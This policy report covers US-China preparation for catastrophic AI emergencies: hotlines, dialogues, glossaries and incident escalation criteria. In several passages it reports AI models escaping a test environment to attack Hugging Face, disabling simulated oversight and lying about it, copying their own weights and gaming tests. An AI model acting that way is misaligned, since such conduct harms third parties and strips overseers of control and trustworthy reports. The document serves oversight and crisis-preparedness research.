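# How Governments Build Common Terms and Working Contacts on Catastrophic AI Risk Before a Crisis

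## What contacts before a crisis are meant to do

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as power and water. An emergency of that size would probably cross borders, because advanced AI systems run on computers in many countries. Most of the companies that build the strongest systems are in the United States and China, which are rivals. Officials, scientists and former diplomats have therefore begun to prepare together for a crisis that may never come. They write glossaries, commission scientific reports, hold unofficial dialogues, rehearse hypothetical emergencies and set up lines for urgent messages. They expect that people who already know each other and use terms the same way will respond faster when something goes wrong.

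### What an emergency could look like

Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines China learning that a laboratory in a third country has trained a very capable system that has started accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to enter networks linked to critical infrastructure. China might want to call the United States, and the two governments might have only minutes to act. In a much smaller, military case, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the craft does next is unintended.

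A small-scale incident of this kind has already happened. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them score well. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved party's systems on their own from start to finish. Both companies are American, so no government had to explain itself to another. If the models had attacked a foreign ministry, the US government would have had to explain the attack to that country's government.

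A model can also be stolen. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to protect weights better. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Semafor, wanted talks with China to cover keeping such models away from "nonstate actors". A government that discovered a theft might need police in another country to seize servers within hours, but asking for help would mean admitting that a dangerous model had got out, which gives the government a reason to delay.

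The most dangerous confusion may be mistaking an attack by an AI system for an attack by a state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran on such a case. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard of a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. Players regarded the attack as an act of war if China was responsible and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both, and in the first half of the game they did not know who or what was responsible.

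### Who would handle it

No single ministry is in charge of an emergency like this. RAND invited players from the US Departments of War (still legally the Department of Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have much of the technical knowledge. They include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. More of the knowledge is inside the companies. As Covino and colleagues point out, no US federal rule requires a company to report incidents involving its internal models, and the July attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. American officials might learn of the next attack only if a company chooses to tell them.

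China has done some of the domestic preparation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) records that a national standards committee, TC260, drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. But a domestic guide does not tell a foreign official whom to call, so someone in Washington with an urgent warning for Beijing may have to guess whether it should go to a general, an internet regulator or a scientist. The range of possible contacts is wide. The standing US-China dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would have a coordinating group and several subgroups, with technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives on both the military and the civilian side.

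### Tracks, expert communities and working ties

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to work on conflict resolution, describes them in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* as formal discussions, typically among high-level political and military leaders, about ceasefires, treaties and other agreements. Participants speak carefully because what they say commits their governments.

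Track 2 talks involve only private experts. The US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. Participants can propose ideas that their governments would have to reject in public, and USIP notes that such talks can maintain communication when officials are not speaking. However, participants cannot make commitments on their governments' behalf.

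In Track 1.5, which lies between the two, private experts meet with officials who attend in a personal capacity. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since some private participants may come with something close to instructions. A delegation that USIP took to Beijing in 2013 included a former national security adviser and a former head of the US Navy, along with serving Pentagon and State Department officials.

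An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whose advice governments use. Its members agree on why a problem matters, what causes it and what counts as good evidence, and they promote the same remedies. The standard account, Haas (1992), *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, explains their influence by uncertainty. Officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, cannot tell what their own country's interest is, so they turn to people who can describe the likely consequences of each choice. If experts in several capitals give similar descriptions, the governments' policies may converge, though Haas grants that the distribution of power between states limits how far this goes. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises most later research for looking only at groups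 of scientists, a restriction that Haas's definition never contained. That restriction would be a problem for work on AI, where the relevant experts include company engineers, soldiers and lawyers.

Transgovernmental networks are direct working ties between agencies of different governments that do not run through heads of state or foreign ministries. For example, two bank regulators might phone each other weekly. *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) defines the underlying relations as direct dealings that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide, and observes that extensive personal contacts among officials make such dealings easier. Independence makes these ties quick but also limits them, because a regulator or a laboratory director cannot order a national network offline.

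### The response as a chain of steps

The claim that early contacts make a joint response faster is too vague to test, so it helps to divide the response into steps that each take time. Somebody has to detect the event. Officials then have to find the right counterpart abroad, convince that person that the warning is honest and accurate, and agree with them on what is happening. Both sides also need authority from their leaders before they can act together, for instance by isolating data centres or shutting down infected machines.

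The July attack illustrates the first step. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion, but Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Covino and colleagues estimate that OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face learned whose system it was roughly ten days after the intrusion. A victim can therefore detect the harm before the system's owner knows that its system is the cause.

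Meetings are supposed to help with the steps between detection and authority. People who have spent two days in a seminar together have each other's numbers and some sense of whether the other person exaggerates, and they have probably already argued about what "loss of control" covers. In theory, they will call each other when an alarming test result arrives on a Sunday. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) states the idea in its title. The players in RAND's exercises reached a similar view. In all four exercises, they wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would understand the threat before they had to coordinate. This is evidence of what experienced Americans think they would lack in a crisis, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese official would have answered the call.

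Each of these middle steps can fail. A rival told that an incident was an accident has good reason to suspect a cover story. Even two honest officials may disagree about whether they face an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The line between officials may also be unsafe. Players in one RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so knowing whom to call would be of little use without a secure line.

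Governments seem to have built more arrangements for detecting risks than for warning each other about them. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries. About two-thirds have relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk, and around 40% have them for emergency coordination and later review. Fewer than 30% have them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, although more than half take part steadily in international bodies and standards work. The assessors used public information, so these figures would not include a confidential channel between two governments.

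A small calculation shows what earlier contact could and could not change. Every number in it is invented.

| Step | Hours without earlier contact | Hours with earlier contact |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | 6 | 6 |
| Find the right counterpart | 12 | 1 |
| Convince the counterpart | 8 | 2 |
| Agree on what is happening | 10 | 3 |
| Get authority to act | 12 | 12 |
| Total before joint action | 48 | 24 |

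The three middle steps fall from 30 hours to 6, and the total halves. Detection and authority still take 18 hours, so even if the middle steps took no time, the response would be far too slow for Ruhl's case, in which the two countries have minutes. An emergency that fast would need automatic detection and leaders who had decided beforehand what their officials may do. Chatham House, a London research institute, makes a related case for ready-made arrangements that states and international organisations can use at once, without negotiating during a crisis.

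The benefit also depends heavily on how slow the other steps are. Suppose detection takes a week, or 168 hours, which is about how long OpenAI needed to find evidence of the escape after the attack began. The total is then 210 hours without earlier contact and 186 with it. The same 24 hours saved now amount to about 11%. (Contact might shorten detection as well, if a worried call from the victim sends the developer to its logs. The table leaves that possibility out.)

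The steps can also overlap. If officials sought authority while the calls were still going on, joint action would begin after 36 hours without earlier contact and after 18 hours with it. The RAND games suggest that the overlap would be limited in the hardest cases, because leaders cannot sensibly approve a response until they know whether they are facing China or a runaway program.

### Reasons for doubt

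The simplest worry is that nobody will answer. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, as Fortune reported in *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship, the phone rang unanswered, and the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the military line for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings. On anything sensitive, they said they would check with their leadership, and nothing followed. In the table's terms, the Americans had found their counterparts, but those counterparts lacked the authority to respond. The agreement behind the line allows 48 hours or more for a reply, so the slower invented timetable would run out before anyone had discussed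 the problem. The incident channel that the United States and China were still planning in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, could have the same problem.

Contacts also leave their jobs. A successor takes over the phone number but has to earn trust again, and an election or a purge can remove many contacts at once.

Officials on both sides also suspect that the other wants contact for something else. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI dialogue with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while Senator Andy Kim, a former diplomat, thought that the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship. According to Fortune, Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official, accused China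 of closing and reopening channels to show displeasure or approval. A government that can close a channel in this way can also ask for a concession before reopening it.

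## Agreeing on terms for AI risks and incidents

Two officials who reach each other in an emergency can still lose hours if they mean different things by "incident" or "control". Scientists and governments try to agree on such meanings beforehand by writing glossaries. Scientists, and later governments, have worked with China on nuclear glossaries, and these efforts give some idea of what an AI glossary would require and how much it could settle.

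### Two nuclear glossaries

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years when they decided to write a glossary together. They knew each other well and had interpreters and bilingual members, but they kept finding that they understood the same terms differently. In April 2006 they concluded that a joint glossary was feasible. The Chinese side drew up the first list of terms, and small teams from both countries worked on it by email and in joint meetings. Six American and ten Chinese reviewers commented on the draft, including a researcher from the Chinese military's armaments department. The teams settled the text in November 2007 and published it the next year as the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which has about 1,000 terms.

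Most entries were easy. One side proposed a term, the other accepted a translation, and the teams printed the pair. Some terms had a single meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. The hardest words had several meanings within one language, because groups such as soldiers and diplomats use them differently. The teams often agreed on one translation for such a word but listed the competing meanings beside it. They took definitions from existing texts where they could, which probably saved a good deal of argument. They preferred international documents, then government ones, then standard reference works.

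The two sides therefore had to negotiate less than the figure of 1,000 suggests. When the teams could not agree on a term, they wanted readers to learn how the other side uses it and to remember that a plain statement may be ambiguous. That advice may be the most useful part of the glossary in a crisis. The teams also put the glossary online with every change visible and planned a formal review about a year after publication. The National Academies later recorded reviews of its impact and a few added terms.

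Governments were slower. According to the foreword of the P5 Working Group's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated the drafting from 2012 to 2015. China submitted the first edition on behalf of all five in May 2015, and the five finished a revised edition at the end of 2021. The National Academies credit the scientists' glossary with leading to the official one. They are describing their own project, but the link is plausible because China had a leading part in both.

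The glossary may also have been the easiest job on the five governments' list. BASIC (2018), a British research group, records that at an early meeting France, Britain and the United States agreed on a joint response to nuclear weapons accidents, but China and Russia did not feel able to join. BASIC knew of no later work on the idea. The governments took up other projects, with Britain leading on verifying disarmament, France on a common reporting format and China on the glossary. In an AI emergency, officials would need something much closer to a joint accident plan than to a list of definitions.

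The European Leadership Network's *The P5 Process* (2019) quotes an observer who dismissed the whole five-power process, which produced the glossary among other things, as "nothing but an exercise in public relations management". The Network itself, a research group on European security, wanted practical measures to reduce nuclear risks. In the glossary's defence, five governments, some of them bitter rivals, did approve one text in four languages and then revise it. It is much harder to establish whether anyone has used it to clear up a misunderstanding in a crisis.

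### Glossaries for AI

Allies have agreed on terms faster. The European Union and the United States published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and an expanded edition in April 2024, through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. Even with this shared vocabulary, the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, set quite different conditions for reporting an incident.

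The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has focused on defining "incident". Its staff compared existing rules and databases and found that they differed on whether an incident must cause actual harm or can include a near miss. In 2024 the OECD therefore defined two terms. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, which lets officials compare reports from different countries. The definitions and framework are not binding, and China is not an OECD member.

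Researchers have searched published material for concerns that the United States and China share. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by technical and policy leaders, and Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 government and corporate documents. Such studies can suggest which terms a glossary should include, but they cannot show what an official would mean by those terms on the phone.

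The main attempt to compare American and Chinese terms is a Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Its participants chose a looser method than the nuclear scientists did, with each side writing its own definitions and the two lists placed side by side. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, appeared in August 2024, nearly five years after the talks began. The Americans added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. They drew on government publications where they could, but none of the definitions is official.

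This method produces less agreement and can hide how much the two sides skipped. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), participants proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each side then defined nine of them, leaving 11 without paired definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, defended the approach in China Daily: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The entries on weapons also differ in emphasis. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts begin by dividing weapons into offensive and defensive ones. The American entries don't make that division, but they do separate lethal weapons from non-lethal ones.

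Even precise definitions can be a poor guide to action. The American experts call a risk catastrophic if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or would immediately put at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment out of use. A fifth of the U.S. population is about 68 million people. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The two thresholds for harm to people differ by a factor of more than a million. An American official who tells a Chinese counterpart that an event is "potentially catastrophic" could be using either definition.

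### Anquan and shikong

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI specialists usually separate the two, using "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for deliberate attacks and theft. Suppose an American official wants to reassure Beijing that nobody is attacking it, and writes that a rogue program is "a safety incident, not a security incident". If a translator uses *anquan* for both words, the message becomes "an *anquan* incident, not an *anquan* incident". A good translator would write "accident" and "attack" instead, but has to know which meaning the official intended, and a short written alert provides little context.

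The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so a translator working into English has to choose between them. If China proposed talks on AI *anquan*, the Americans could send model testers if the translation said "safety", or cyber officers if it said "security". Chinese standards for generative AI also use the word to cover politically forbidden content, so an "AI *anquan* incident" might be a chatbot producing banned text. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal a change of emphasis, but the two names are identical in a Chinese translation that uses *anquan* for both words.

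Nuclear specialists have also had this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *anquan* for nuclear safety and a different word, *anbao* (安保), for nuclear security. But the scientists' 2008 book is called a "nuclear security glossary" in English, while its Chinese title uses *he anquan*, the agency's term for nuclear safety. The Chinese catalogue entry lists it under nuclear engineering and *anquan* technology. AI officials could adopt *anbao* for attacks and theft, although in everyday Chinese the word suggests guards and physical protection. It may be simpler to avoid relying on a single word and state whether anyone intended the event.

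*Shikong* (失控) looks easier, because it joins the characters for "lose" and "control". Chinese speakers use it for AI systems, but also for skidding cars, crowds and political situations. In the American half of the dialogue's glossary, "loss of control" means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for reasons that include deception or self-replication by the system. A separate entry covers an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version, a design fault or technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In another, the AI weapon may be doing exactly what a commander ordered, but governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's escalation was deliberate.

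*Shikong* can describe both a runaway program and a runaway crisis, which require different responses. Officials facing a runaway program need to isolate computers, perhaps with the other country's help, while officials in a runaway crisis may need to pull back forces. A useful message would therefore specify what is out of control, who has tried to stop it and what happened when they did.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington, AI in Beijing

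A disagreement over names became public in September 2026, when the US and Chinese governments announced the results of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, including a new dialogue and an incident channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in a passage quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House also wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

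Washington had announced a joint decision with Beijing to use a new name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", but none of its eight items mentions the new name. When reporters asked about the difference, a ministry spokesperson treated the name as an American preference. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said that China respects the American side's "choice of the term" and suggested more exchanges "to seek consensus".

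A Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026), uses both terms. It translates the White House's term as *chaoji zhineng*, literally "super intelligence", but in its account of the leaders' conversation, both Xi and Trump speak of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

Diplomats often leave wording vague so that each side can accept it, and the vagueness probably helped here. Trump got his preferred term, Xi did not have to adopt it, and the dialogue went ahead. A translator can swap "SI" in one text for "AI" in the other without changing the meaning, as long as everyone knows the two terms are equivalent.

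The swap stops working if the American term acquires its own meaning. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were good at hacking, but few researchers would call them superintelligent in that sense, so an official who took the term literally could conclude that a similar attack was not an "SI incident". According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an executive order of September 29 gave US agencies until November 28 to write a legal definition. If that definition covers everything Americans used to call AI, the difference in names is harmless, but a narrower one could leave China expecting warnings that US officials believe they have no duty to send.

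The other half of the phrase is more worrying because, as Stan points out, the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, likewise found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Vague terms make an agreement easier to sign, but they leave a duty officer to decide at short notice what the terms mean.

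### Testing the criteria for an international alert

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to write criteria that such an officer could apply. Their eight tests run in sequence. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether existing rules exclude that kind of event, as they often do for military uses. A short list of events then calls for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. (The group borrowed this idea from the international health rules, which require countries to report certain diseases at the first case.)

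If nothing on the list applies, the assessor checks whether the event shares a root cause with earlier ones and should be judged together with them. The assessor then rates the severity of the harm on a five-level scale, and checks whether containing it requires other countries and whether permanent damage has effects abroad. Finally, the assessor checks for near misses. The result is "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, or "discard".

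The group then worked through ten incidents, nearly all of them well documented, and asked what their criteria would have produced.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
| An agent platform left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
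| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a future school shooter | Discard | AI not a cause |
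| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversible effects |
| A pro-Russian network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversible effects |

Gomez and colleagues applied only their own criteria to these cases. They based their criticism of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 on reading the rules, so the study does not count the incidents that either law would have missed. Their main objection is that both laws, in most cases, require reporting only after harm has occurred. By their reading, a California developer whose model weights were stolen would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or property damage. Yet the developer, who is the first to know about the theft, usually cannot see what the thieves do next.

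They also object that the laws treat incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 abusive images an hour, but each image on its own might rate as moderate. Some thresholds are too vague to apply quickly, such as the EU test of whether someone has infringed obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. The group prefers the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, which use measurable tests such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

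Some harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI has disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that escalates such harm would always be triggered, but ignoring it would miss a large problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest alerts for abnormal changes in the rate. That would need common categories, which the companies do not have. OpenAI counts mental health risk factors, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude.

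The study gives good reasons to settle definitions before thresholds, but it is weaker as a test of the criteria. The same group wrote the criteria, picked the ten incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might judge differently. There was also no independent list of incidents that deserved an international response, so the study can't firmly establish which ones the criteria missed. Some of the results look fragile because they depend on a judgment that several moderate harms add up to a severe one. For the Grok images and the psychological harm, the group reports that severity triggered escalation once it judged the events together, although neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm.

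Two other results would matter a great deal between Washington and Beijing. The military exclusion could remove the incidents that the two armed forces most need to explain to each other, including Ruhl's lost American craft in the South China Sea. The coding agent, the group's example of loss of control, produced only an alert. Because the operator was unknown, it was hard to tell whether a person had lost control of the agent or had told it to attack. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) identifies loss of control, manipulation and psychological harm as among the areas where definitions are weakest.

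### One attack under two definitions

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much definitions can differ. Under a rule like California's, as Gomez and colleagues read it, an official would look for deaths, injuries or property damage, find at most a contained break-in, and probably conclude that the company had nothing to report. That law also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, even without confirmed harm, but a company lawyer could argue that the models broke out of their test environment without deceiving anyone.

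Under the study's own criteria, the same official should instead escalate at once, because AI caused the event, it was not military, and the developer had lost control. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS describes the agent as having "reportedly escaped", which fits this second reading.

Even the term "lost control" can be disputed. Under the American experts' definition, humans must be *unable* to direct or oversee the system. For about a week, nobody at OpenAI was overseeing the models. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI might have been able to shut the models down at any time if it had looked. An official who reads "unable" strictly could argue that OpenAI had control throughout but failed to use it.

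Suppose the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. An American official using the harm-based rule would see no reason to call Beijing, but a Chinese official using the control-based rule would expect a call immediately. If the Chinese official found the intruder in the ministry's logs, Washington's silence would look like concealment or evidence that the US government was behind the attack. If both governments used the control-based rule, they would avoid this misunderstanding, but they could end up making so many calls about minor escapes that people stop taking them seriously.

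A narrower rule could leave out the disputed words. Each government could promise to call the other when it learns that an AI system run from its territory has entered a network in the other country without permission, even if the system has done no harm. Officials would still have to agree on what "entered" means, but they could use logs to check whether it had happened. Governments would also have to exempt their own spying, since the rule would otherwise require them to disclose it.

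## Scientific reports and summits that give officials common concepts

Officials who share a definition of loss of control may still disagree about how it could happen, how likely it is and which warning signs matter. Governments have tried to narrow such disagreements through international scientific assessments. Experts review the research and officials from many countries comment on drafts, so everyone can then argue from the same text. The main assessment of catastrophic AI risk is the International AI Safety Report. World leaders asked for it at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its editions have come out shortly before later summits.

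### Who writes the Safety Report

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. Britain also supplies the secretariat and has agreed to keep doing so until the report has a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). More than 30 people wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

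The nominees can influence the text but cannot veto it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The panel sees a near-final version, and the chair tries to bring its members to agreement. If that fails, the chair decides, down to the final wording. Members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under a similar arrangement for the 2026 edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writing team had full discretion.

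The UK government took some inspiration for these rules from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC gives governments much more power by having them approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and lets a reluctant government weaken a sentence, but the government cannot easily disown that sentence afterwards. Nominating someone to the Safety Report's panel does not commit a government to the report's findings. Leaving the wording to the chair is still probably the better choice for a field that changes within months.

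Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list from July 2025 names 31 people, roughly half of whom worked for governments or international bodies. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, the United States a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and China an academic, Zeng Yi. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described the role in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as a conduit to the country's AI experts. An official who has had to comment on a chapter about loss of control has at least encountered the argument before an emergency, which may matter more than how many people download the report.

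The network has gaps where it would be needed most. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio said that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Several leading American companies reviewed the draft, but no company from mainland China appears among the industry reviewers. China did nominate a panel member, and two Tsinghua professors served as senior advisers.

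### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report described loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The 2026 edition changed the ending, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, which call for a different kind of response. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses "no clear path", although it came out six months after the 2026 edition.

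The July attack on Hugging Face probably does not count as a loss of control under the newer standard, because stopping it was not extremely costly. The case for using the term is stronger under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, where the test is whether humans are losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The 2026 edition is more helpful on how control might be lost. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions. A system would need the capability to undermine human control, for example by hiding its actions or copying itself to other machines. It would need a propensity to use that capability, because of its training or because somebody told it to. And people would have to deploy it where it could do damage. How much damage depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can access and is permitted to do.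 A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent that can rent cloud computers.

In a first phone call, officials could use these conditions to ask what the system can do, whether it has resisted control before, and what it is connected to. The last question is likely to be the easiest to answer under pressure, and the answer would also help officials decide what to disconnect.

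The writers openly report that experts disagree. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think human extinction is plausible. The writers trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. This explanation is more useful to a government than an average of the two opinions, because officials can check each expectation as new systems appear.

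The evidence in the 2026 edition came mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Since the 2025 edition, models had also become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. But agents still failed at longer tasks, and the report concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

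That conclusion was soon out of date. On September 23, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* said that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. The writers had anticipated some need for speed and published two shorter updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Even so, an annual report is a better source of concepts than of current facts. A duty officer who relied on the February text in July would have known the right questions to ask but had an outdated idea of the danger.

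### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits were meant to help governments coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI (TIME, 2026). Their declarations are much shorter than the Safety Report, but governments signed them.

| Summit | Words used | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "severe risks" | Signed | Did not sign |
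| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Signed | Signed |

The summits first addressed catastrophic risk at Bletchley, where 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The ministers at Seoul used the milder word "severe" but gave examples, including help with chemical or biological weapons and systems able to "evade human oversight". Those examples are more useful than the word "catastrophic" to an official deciding whether to raise an alarm.

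The Paris statement dropped both the strong adjective and the examples, and dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and work. Britain and the United States both refused to sign, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, while US Vice President JD Vance had used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

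In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations initially signed the summit declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later counted 91 endorsers. The declaration's sentence on secure AI presents it as a foundation for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". The declaration contains no concrete commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the meeting as a shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits worldwide.

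Changes of government and the hosts' own priorities probably explain more of the weakening in the language than diplomats' efforts to attract signatures, since the United States and China both signed the strongest text as well as the New Delhi one. India, for example, hosted the first summit in the Global South and wanted to talk about access to AI. By 2026 catastrophic risk had largely moved out of the declarations and into the scientific reports, which governments can welcome without agreeing to anything in them.

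### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

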